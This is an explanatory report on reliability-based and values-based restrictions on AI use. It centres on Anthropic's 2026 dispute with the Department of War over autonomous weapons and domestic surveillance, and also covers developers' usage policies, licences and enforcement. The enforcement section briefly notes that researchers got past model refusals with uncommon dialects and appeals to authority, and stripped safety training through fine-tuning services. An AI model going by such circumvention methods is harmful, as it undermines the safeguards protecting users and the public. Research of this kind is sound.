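# Reliability-based and values-based restrictions on the use of AI systems

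## What is the difference between a reliability-based and a values-based restriction?

A use restriction is a rule by which a seller, licensor or regulator forbids a particular use of a product or sets conditions on it. AI developers impose many such rules and defend them in two main ways. A reliability-based restriction is based on the claim that the system is technically unfit for the task, so it should end once someone shows that the system is fit. A values-based restriction is based on a moral or political objection to the use, so it applies however well the system performs.

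Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a reason of each kind in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). The US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) wanted its contract for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to include an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use Claude for everything the law allows. Amodei insisted on two exceptions. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, and that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". Better engineering could in principle remove his objection about reliability, but not his objection to surveillance.

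### The forms a restriction takes

The most familiar form of restriction is a contract term. AI developers usually gather these terms in a usage policy, which lists forbidden and conditional uses and binds the customers who agree to it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow or end the customer's access. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

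A developer can also build the restriction into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running filters that block its output. These measures apply regardless of what the customer has signed. They also block people who have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic tells customers that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

The remaining form of restriction is a legal rule, which can bind every seller and customer at once. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* contrasts law with contract terms in its title, and Amodei accepted much of the point. He said in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from the day after his statement, that these questions belong to Congress in the long run and that Anthropic was drawing a line in the meantime.

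Any reason can stand behind any form. A legislature may ban a device because it fails or because voters find its purpose repugnant, and a developer may train a refusal for either reason. The wording of a rule therefore seldom reveals its kind. Anthropic's general policy forbids customers to develop or operate targeting software for weapons, and Anthropic attaches no reason to the clause. (The company may agree different terms with government customers.)

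### The perfect-performance test

A reliability-based restriction would no longer be needed if the system did the task perfectly, whereas a values-based restriction would remain because it is there for a reason other than poor performance.

Anthropic's restriction on unsupervised medical diagnosis is reliability-based, at least for the most part. A qualified person with authority to change Claude's diagnosis must review it before it is given as advice to someone who might rely on it. If Claude never misdiagnosed anyone, this review would take time and cost money without improving accuracy. Anthropic's exemptions also suggest that the restriction is about reliability. Where the law permits, customers may skip the review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim, where a mistake would not harm that person. The related requirement to tell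 people that AI had a part in the advice is harder to explain by reliability, because a patient might want to know that even if the system were flawless.

A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would also end once they were reliable enough, if reliability were its only ground. Amodei wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he told CBS News that Anthropic was "not categorically against" them. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal publication Lawfare, concluded that Anthropic's objection concerned only current technology, not principle. Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government and meant this as a clarification. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), five scholars from law, political theory, international relations, engineering and ethics, drew the same conclusion with regret in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*. They argued that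 an appeal to present shortcomings leaves open the use of these weapons once the technology is good enough, and they thought it also draws attention away from deeper objections to machines that choose human targets.

An AI system that performed perfectly would make mass surveillance worse. Amodei's example was the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful AI system could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined a government that records every conversation in public places and uses AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He feared an accurate record of those loyalties and called domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate". The restriction stays for that reason.

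The ban on help with biological weapons also passes the test as a lasting restriction, but for a different reason. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to design, produce or deploy such weapons because of the fear that Claude would do the job well, not that it would do it badly. In the January essay, Amodei worried that models could give people who want to commit mass murder the skill they lack, through step-by-step advice over weeks or months.

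A restriction based on this third ground is a capability-based control, which someone imposes because a product works well enough to be dangerous in some hands or uses. Almost everyone also objects morally to biological weapons, but that objection does not explain when the safeguards start. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a policy that calls for specific security and deployment measures once a model reaches certain thresholds of capability or use, including some that concern chemical and biological weapons production. A model too weak to help an attacker needs no filter to prevent it from helping. Better performance therefore removes the case for a reliability-based restriction and creates the case for a capability-based control, but leaves a values-based objection unchanged.

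### What follows from the definitions

A reliability-based restriction could be lifted if the system became fit for the use in question. It rests on something measurable, such as how often the system picks the wrong target. Offering to improve the system is a relevant response only if the restriction is based on the system's defects.

Amodei's argument about weapons had all of this in outline. He limited his claim to the systems available at the time and offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable, which he said it had not accepted. He told CBS News that the work could have included prototypes in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. But he gave no acceptable error rate and described no trial that a weapon would have to pass, so the department had no way to show that a system met his condition for lifting the restriction.

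A values-based restriction implies none of these things. Amodei did not offer to help build more accurate domestic surveillance, and no level of accuracy would have met his objection. The two kinds of restriction differ in what would end them, which does not determine how long they last. A values-based restriction can end because people revise their values, and a reliability-based one could last forever if the system never became fit. The legislation Amodei wanted would not end his restriction, because if Congress banned the practice, the restriction would move from a contract into law.

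### Mixed restrictions

A mixed restriction is one that someone defends on grounds of both reliability and values. Amodei's restriction on fully autonomous weapons is mixed, although he emphasised reliability. In the same passage, he added that without proper oversight nobody could rely on these weapons to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist.

Amodei separated the two concerns more clearly for CBS News. The reliability concern was that a machine might shoot a civilian or a soldier on its own side. The oversight concern was that one person or a small group could command an army of 10 million drones, with no soldiers in between who could refuse. Lack of oversight had been the main fear he expressed about such weapons in the January essay, where he warned of too few "fingers on the button".

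A drone army that never misfires and carries out every order makes that fear worse, so on the oversight ground the restriction passes the test and remains in place. Amodei did suggest a condition for lifting it, which is new oversight mechanisms, perhaps with a role for branches of government other than the executive. But that condition is political, and engineers cannot meet it by improving the model. A values-based restriction therefore need not include a condition for lifting it, though its author may set one.

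The restriction on surveillance also became mixed, gaining a reliability ground that it did not have in Amodei's statement. On 27 February, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic still gave separate grounds for the two restrictions. It said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Ten days later it sued. In a passage of the complaint that Wittes quoted, Anthropic described its judgement that Claude could not "safely or reliably" be used for either purpose.

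Lifting a mixed restriction requires resolving every objection that would be enough on its own to keep it in place. A customer could pay for years of reliability work, receive a flawless system and still be refused because of concerns about oversight. Amodei's public remarks suggest this position on weapons, since he asked for both reliable systems and an agreement about who controls them.

### Two difficulties with the test

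People disagree about what "perfectly" means when a task has a moral component. Arithmetic has an agreed standard of success and much of diagnosis nearly does, but military targeting does not. Dorsey and colleagues explain that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage. Deciding what is "excessive" requires judgement, and competent officers can disagree about it.

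Someone who regards targeting as a matter of correct identification will consider a system perfect if it never hits the wrong person, and will then drop the restriction. Someone who believes that a human must decide on each killing will reply that no machine can do the task perfectly, because the human decision is part of the task. The two could agree on every fact about the machine and still answer the test differently. Dorsey and colleagues lean towards the second answer, since they read the law as presupposing human judgement. Amodei gave support to both answers in the same interview, where he spoke of wrong targets and friendly fire but also counted the right of military officers to make decisions about war themselves among "fundamental principles". Even judging a system by its error rate involves a moral choice, because someone must decide how many wrongful deaths are tolerable.

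Vague names for the task add to the difficulty. Wittes pointed out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. The term could cover cameras at the Pentagon's entrance that match faces against images of known terrorists, or large datasets on the spread of a disease. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that, on a simple definition, any mass collection of data that an AI system examines is mass surveillance. Few people would object to a perfect system for tracking disease, so the moral objection applies to only part of what a ban using that definition would forbid.

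The other difficulty is that people may give different reasons for the same clause. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) presents both of Anthropic's limits as ethical red lines. National Catholic Register's *Anthropic's Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate* reports the Vatican's repeated opposition to autonomous weapons, a moral ground for the limit on those weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, the case for Anthropic's position is purely technical: large language models such as Claude are the wrong tool for the job. Opinio Juris published both readings. On the day of Amodei's statement, its *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) put a principled ethical and legal stance at the centre of the dispute, ahead of technical performance.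 Four days later, Dorsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's case rested mainly on reliability.

All of these people can support the same clause while the systems remain unreliable. If a system passes whatever trial the developer sets, the technical reason no longer applies but the Vatican's still does, and the clause's supporters will find that they had agreed only on its wording. The test therefore classifies reasons, and it can classify a restriction only after someone has settled whose reasons count. For a contract term, the reasons that count are normally the developer's, because the developer wrote the term and can waive it. The members of a legislature, however, may have no single reason in common.

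### Four measures of comparison

Whether a developer restricts a use because the system is unreliable or because it objects to the use could matter in negotiation, law, public opinion and the evidence the developer needs. A customer can answer a claim of unfitness with test results or money for research, but neither answers a moral objection. Courts and regulators may or may not care why a seller restricts a use, a question that makers of drugs and medical devices faced long before AI developers did. The public may trust a company's engineers to know their product's limits and still resent its executives for forbidding uses on moral grounds. A developer can cite a failure rate to support a claim that a system is unfit, but a failure rate alone cannot show that a use is wrong.

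## Which uses do AI developers restrict, and what reasons do they give?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all publish lists of forbidden uses, but they seldom explain individual items. Amodei gave his reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance in a statement and in interviews, not in Anthropic's usage policy. The other companies' main documents are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers models that anyone can download; and the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers.

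The table sorts the main clauses by reason. "Implied" marks a reason that the wording suggests but the company does not state.

| | Unfitness | Moral objection | Danger from competence | Legal compliance | No specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Professional review of high-risk advice (implied) | Police uses that impair civil liberties (implied) | Dual-use cyber and life-science work (implied) | Illegal activity | Weapons; sexual content |
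| OpenAI | Professional involvement in licensed advice (implied) | Unreviewed high-stakes actions; political campaigning | Training rival models on outputs | Illicit activity (implied) | Weapons; gambling |
| Google | Human supervision of high-risk decisions (implied) | None | None | Illegal activity | Tracking without consent; sexual content |
| Meta | Disclosure of known dangers (implied) | None | None | Illegal activity | Military use; critical infrastructure |
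| Microsoft | Uses where model limitations make bad output likely | None | None | Social scoring; emotion inference (implied) | Face recognition for US local police |

Only Microsoft openly restricts uses on the grounds that its systems are unfit for them. OpenAI explains its restrictions the most, but it usually gives one sentence for a whole group of clauses. For example, "Everyone has a right to safety and security" introduces its bans on weapons, real-money gambling and unlicensed advice. Meta lists military use and critical infrastructure among activities that risk death or injury, which could arise whether the model fails or works as intended.

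### Conditions and flat prohibitions

Restrictions meant to guard against a model's mistakes usually allow the use under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic's rules on professional review and disclosure cover eleven areas, including medical diagnosis, law, credit, housing and employment. Anthropic says it has these rules because of what is at stake for the individual and because someone must remain accountable.

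Doubt about the model is easier to see in Anthropic's rules for hardware. If Claude's output steers a vehicle or adjusts a drug dose without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. The equipment, or a controller independent of Claude, must also enforce limits on variables such as speed and dose. These precautions make sense only if the model's output could be wrong or manipulated.

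OpenAI similarly prohibits customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that the companies also sell products for the uses they warn about. OpenAI's service terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. Anthropic's position is easier to defend because its rules allow medical use under review, whereas OpenAI disclaimed diagnosis and treatment altogether.

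Developers more often ban a use outright when they object to the use itself than when they doubt the system's reliability. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to find content for a government to censor. OpenAI forbids real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Microsoft forbids face recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. None of the three companies makes an exception for cases where a qualified person checks the results.

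When developers fear that a model will perform a dangerous task well, they often base access on who the user is. Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity and life-science requests by default, but professionals can apply through verification programmes for adjusted safeguards, which can allow requests that are blocked for other users.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Microsoft prohibits uses in which its system is likely to produce undesired content "due to limitations in the models". This is a reliability-based restriction, but it is a flat prohibition that applies even with human review. A use would no longer be prohibited once the models improved enough to remove the limitation.

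Meta's ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure may also be a reliability-based restriction. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even with government certification. Certification shows that the operator is competent but doesn't establish that Llama is, so the ban is consistent with doubts about the model, though Meta does not say whether those doubts are its reason.

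Some restrictions based on moral objections also have conditions. OpenAI forbids face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, Google forbids tracking people without their consent, and Anthropic forbids scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent. Consent addresses the objection that someone is being watched or judged against their will, but it does not make a system more accurate. What a condition requires is therefore a better clue to the reason for a restriction than whether the restriction has a condition.

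Human review can both catch errors and keep a person responsible, so a rule requiring it doesn't by itself show whether the developer's reason is reliability or values. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and medicine, and it lists the rule under the principle that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives. In its 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI asks for both AI that is "reliable enough for the purpose" and humans who bear moral responsibility for the outcome.

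Anthropic also treats some similar decisions differently without explaining why. A customer may use Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum case if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, but customers under the general policy may not use it to suggest whether a prisoner should get parole, even with the same review. Reliability alone can hardly explain the difference, since a mistake could be serious in either case.

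Developers also leave room for exceptions to flat prohibitions. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, Google may allow a prohibited use if its public benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and Meta invites governments and researchers to ask about prohibited uses of Llama.

### Liability, competition and law

Developers may also restrict a use to limit their own liability, a reason separate from the model's fitness or the morality of the use. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the 2025 version of OpenAI's advice rule this way. Bloomberg Government, in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, described such terms as a way for developers to shift liability to users. The wording of OpenAI's rule gives this reading some support, because the rule applies to advice that requires a licence, and whether advice requires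 one depends on the law, not on the model's accuracy.

OpenAI bans the use of its models' outputs to train rival models, possibly to limit competition. The reason it gives is safety, since training can transfer capabilities to another model without the safeguards that should go with them. But the ban covers only models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own, and a poorly safeguarded model can be dangerous without being a competitor. Such bans are common. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveyed 30 developers and found that 16 prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service.

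Other clauses follow legislation. Microsoft wrote that it had designed its code of conduct to align better with new rules such as the EU AI Act. Its bans on social scoring and on scraping faces from the internet match prohibitions in that law. OpenAI revised its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's first prohibitions took effect. Klyman traced clauses in the policies of the Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek, including a ban on content that subverts state power, to Chinese regulatory guidance. A company may copy such a rule only to comply with the law, even if the legislators had a moral purpose.

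### How common each restriction is

Klyman collected policies up to April 2024 and recorded which of 127 restrictions each of the 30 developers had adopted. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, while OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each explicitly prohibited by 26 developers. Only eight developers restricted medical advice, and only seven prohibited weapons-related content, the same number as prohibited surveillance.

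Fewer developers explicitly banned content that harms or sexually exploits children (21) than banned misinformation. Klyman inferred from this that some companies may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. This is weak evidence, because all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content in general, which makes a separate clause on child abuse material less necessary.

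Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children. All except DeepSeek set special requirements for high-stakes uses. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a clause on developing weapons, and only they had extensive restrictions on surveillance and criminal justice.

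On this evidence, the largest developers agree more about supervising consequential decisions than about refusing to serve armies or police forces. Klyman's figures show no such gap, perhaps because that sample included many small companies with short policies. Neither study sorted the forbidden uses it counted by the developer's reason, so neither can show how many restrictions are reliability-based or values-based.

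### Changes over time

Google's best-known commitments covered its own conduct rather than its customers'. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The pledges were values-based, and the executives did not argue that better technology had answered the earlier objections.

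OpenAI gave less explanation when it rewrote its usage policy in January 2024. Klyman noted that the company had deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. In its changelog, OpenAI wrote only that it had made the policy clearer and added guidance for particular services. It did not mention the deletion or say whether it had originally adopted the prohibition for moral or technical reasons.

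OpenAI's current policy still forbids developing or using weapons, but it allows national security work that the company has reviewed and approved. Its 2026 principles do not completely rule out help with targeting. This time OpenAI explained the shift, citing changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

The conditional rules have changed too, mainly in whom they cover. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The 2026 rule applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so it no longer seems to cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

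An early Anthropic policy required a qualified professional to review content before a business gave it to consumers. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* confined the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output and justified them by "public welfare and social equity implications". The current rules cover anyone who uses Claude to advise or decide about an individual in a high-risk area. Anthropic still has not set a level of accuracy at which human review would no longer be required.

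### Licences for models that anyone can download

Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download a model's numerical parameters and run it on their own machine. A responsible-AI licence lets people copy and modify such a model but forbids a list of uses. BigScience, an international research coalition, used one for its language model BLOOM. Meta's custom licence for Llama is similar.

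Most popular open-weight models have no such list. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 21.2% had a use policy, while 61.4% came under permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

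Open-source licences leave little room for use restrictions. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence may not prohibit use in any field, so it cannot exclude weapons research or police work. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in their documentation. Chae and colleagues explain that the broad rights granted by an open-source licence often override a separate list of prohibitions.

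Even a well-drafted licence covers conduct that the developer cannot observe. Meta tells developers who download Llama models that it cannot see their inputs or outputs unless they share them. Klyman reported an argument that these licences are ineffective because the first user has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user, whom the developer cannot sue directly. It is also uncertain whether a court would enforce the terms at all. Klyman nevertheless expected most companies to comply, because their lawyers avoid risk and most users do not want to do anything prohibited.

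Developers may prohibit more uses when enforcement is difficult. The open-weight developers in Klyman's survey prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman suggested, as one possible explanation, that a prohibition burdens a developer less if the developer cannot enforce it against individual users.

### How developers enforce restrictions

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict its use by other means as well as by contract. In a statement that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) described limits in both its usage policies and its standards for how models behave. Klyman reports that OpenAI removed some prohibited content from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

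Trained refusals work better for forbidden content than for conditions on use. A model can often recognise a request for malicious software, but it cannot detect whether a doctor will check its diagnosis before a patient reads it. Developers therefore rely heavily on contracts to enforce reliability-based restrictions that require professional review. In 2025, Baker Donelson observed that OpenAI's terms on advice had changed but ChatGPT would go on answering legal and medical questions as before.

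Refusals can also fail. Klyman cited experiments in which researchers got around them with uncommon dialects and appeals to authority. Other researchers removed a model's safety training by using the developer's own fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on new examples.

Monitoring lets a developer catch some prohibited uses that its models fail to refuse. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders and allows appeals. Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies of Llama, but it can monitor the models it runs itself. According to ConductAtlas, customers who use those hosted models agree that Meta may keep their content to detect violations.

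Outsiders have had little information about how well these restrictions work. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

All of these methods become weaker when a customer runs the model on a closed network, as military and intelligence agencies do for classified work. If the network has no connection to the developer, the developer cannot read requests, notice a pattern of misuse or cut off an account. Any trained refusals remain in the model, but the customer may have negotiated a version that refuses less. When OpenAI described its agreement with the Pentagon, it wrote that other laboratories had reduced or removed their safety guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI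 competes with those laboratories and was promoting its own deal at the time.

If a model refuses few requests and the developer cannot monitor its use, the contract is the only remaining restriction, and the developer must rely on the customer to obey it or admit a breach. OpenAI accepts in its national security principles that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. It proposes that government oversight officials with the necessary access monitor high-risk uses instead, using audit logs or automated misuse detection where the risk justifies them.

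## How did each kind fare when Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon?

Anthropic could not see how the Department of War used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so its restrictions depended entirely on the Department's promise to obey them. Between autumn 2025 and March 2026, the company tried to keep the policy's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It defended the weapons ban mainly on grounds of reliability and the surveillance ban, in public, on grounds of values. The Department rejected both bans. The fullest account of the talks is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling from 27 August in one of the lawsuits Anthropic brought afterwards.

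### From accepted terms to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the contract's term for the use of fully autonomous weapons.

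For more than a year, these two prohibitions caused no trouble. While they were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Department changed its position that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in its other lawsuit, dates the change to September. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued over them by email and traded draft contract language.

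On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to all AI suppliers. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. The order made no distinction between reasons for a restriction, so an official persuaded by Anthropic's case on weapons would still have needed Hegseth's permission to act on it. By mid-February the Department was pressing four leading AI companies for such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

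The emails grew sharper over the winter. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei seems to have thought the drafting was part of the problem. In a 15 February email to Michael, reproduced in part in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

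Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The government did not dispute the account of the meeting given by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain federal systems as a security threat, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

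### Refusal, designation and a last draft

The Department sent what its officials called a final offer the night before 26 February. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), Anthropic replied that the new language made "virtually no progress" on either use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also objected to "legalese" accompanying the offered safeguards. Amodei told Michael that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and he publicly refused the offer the same day.

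On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to impose its terms of service on the armed forces.

The negotiation nevertheless continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, Anthropic received the formal designation letter, dated 3 March. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at the company or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been very close to a deal. Anthropic sued in two courts and largely won in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department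 of War* records that it lost in Washington, where it has asked for a rehearing.

### The arguments for each restriction

In the emails, Amodei presented both restrictions as conclusions from Claude's training and testing. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A person familiar with the talks told CBS News that Claude sometimes hallucinates (states false things as fact), and that without human judgement such an error could cause an unintended escalation or a failed mission.

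He made two arguments about surveillance. The first was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This is a reliability argument, because engineers could measure how often Claude exceeds its instructions and try to reduce the rate. The second, which has nothing to do with errors, was that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

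In its brief, Anthropic called Claude "not safe" for both autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, but gave different reasons. It said an error by Claude in warfare could contribute to the death of service members or civilians. Its objection to surveillance was that the law failed to account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans. "Not safe" for surveillance therefore meant that Claude might do the job well and the law would not protect the people it watched.

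The difference affects how much deference Anthropic could claim as the product's maker. On 15 January, Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. This division of labour is reasonable for weapons, where the supplier's knowledge of the product complements the customer's knowledge of war. It works less well for surveillance, since training Claude gives Anthropic no special knowledge of how well American law protects privacy.

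Even on weapons, Anthropic had less evidence than the emails might suggest. It said in its 9 March complaint that it had never tested Claude for either use. Amodei was presumably referring to general testing of the model, which can show that Claude makes mistakes but not how often it would choose a wrong target.

Anthropic also said that removing the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. The District Court took these words from a later court filing, so Michael may not have read them during the talks. But he had heard something similar from Amodei, who called for "bright red lines" in his January essay and said in his public refusal that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". These statements covered weapons as well as surveillance, so a negotiator who read them had reason to doubt that a successful trial would settle the weapons question.

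### Anthropic's offers

Only one of Anthropic's offers, joint research on the reliability of autonomous weapons, depended on a reliability argument. Anthropic could have made a similar offer on surveillance, based on the worry that Claude might collect too much, but Amodei mentioned none.

Amodei did not say why the Department had not taken up the research offer. The offer may have had little appeal because research would take time, the Department wanted a contract immediately, and Amodei had named no result that would end the restriction. Accepting it might also have implied that Anthropic would decide when the weapons were ready.

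Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor. A supplier can make this offer whatever its reason for refusing, but the offer fits an objection of conscience better than a concern about safety. Amodei had said that frontier AI systems in general, not only Claude, were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. If he was right, switching to a competitor's model would end Anthropic's involvement but still leave soldiers and civilians in danger.

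The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic offered to make exceptions by phone. In a declaration for the lawsuit, Michael stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) may describe the same discussion. It reports that in early December, Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him.

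Either kind of restriction can have emergency exceptions. Someone who doubts a system's reliability may still prefer it to no defence at all, and someone with a moral objection may think that saving a city matters more. But a phone call to Anthropic would only let the company judge a particular operation, which Amodei had said was the military's job, and would not make Claude more accurate. Whatever Anthropic's leaders actually said, the episode hurt them. In his memorandum of 2 March recommending the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

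Amodei may also have tried to narrow the weapons restriction. Michael wrote to him that "there is no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, which suggests Amodei had proposed one. The distinction could have reduced both the reliability concern and the moral one, because a system that shoots down missiles is less likely to kill the wrong person than one that targets soldiers. Michael rejected the distinction without discussing either concern.

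### The Department's answers

The Department argued in part that the law already dealt with the problem. Officials told CBS News that mass surveillance of the kind Anthropic feared was illegal, that the Pentagon followed the law and that it wanted a licence only for lawful activities. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military wanted neither use.

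Amodei replied to Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance. His main public example was the government's purchase of personal data without a warrant. Officials called mass surveillance illegal while Amodei called some of it legal, probably because they were using the term for different practices. An "all lawful uses" clause would have settled the dispute in the Department's favour by allowing the practice that worried Amodei.

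Michael gave a more direct answer on surveillance to Pirate Wires, after calling both of Anthropic's concerns "red herrings". He said that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Department should not do the same. The comparison is weak, because a government can use what it learns about people to investigate and imprison them. But Michael was answering the moral objection, by accusing Anthropic of a double standard.

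The Department mainly answered that Anthropic should not control military decisions. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael complained in his memorandum of terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

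This argument applies equally to both kinds of restriction, since a vendor is refusing whether it objects on principle or considers its product unfit. The Department could have given a better answer to the reliability argument. It and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic did not supervise those tests. Michael could have proposed that the Department also test Claude for autonomous weapons and judge the results itself. In the exchanges the court describes, the Department argued about authority instead.

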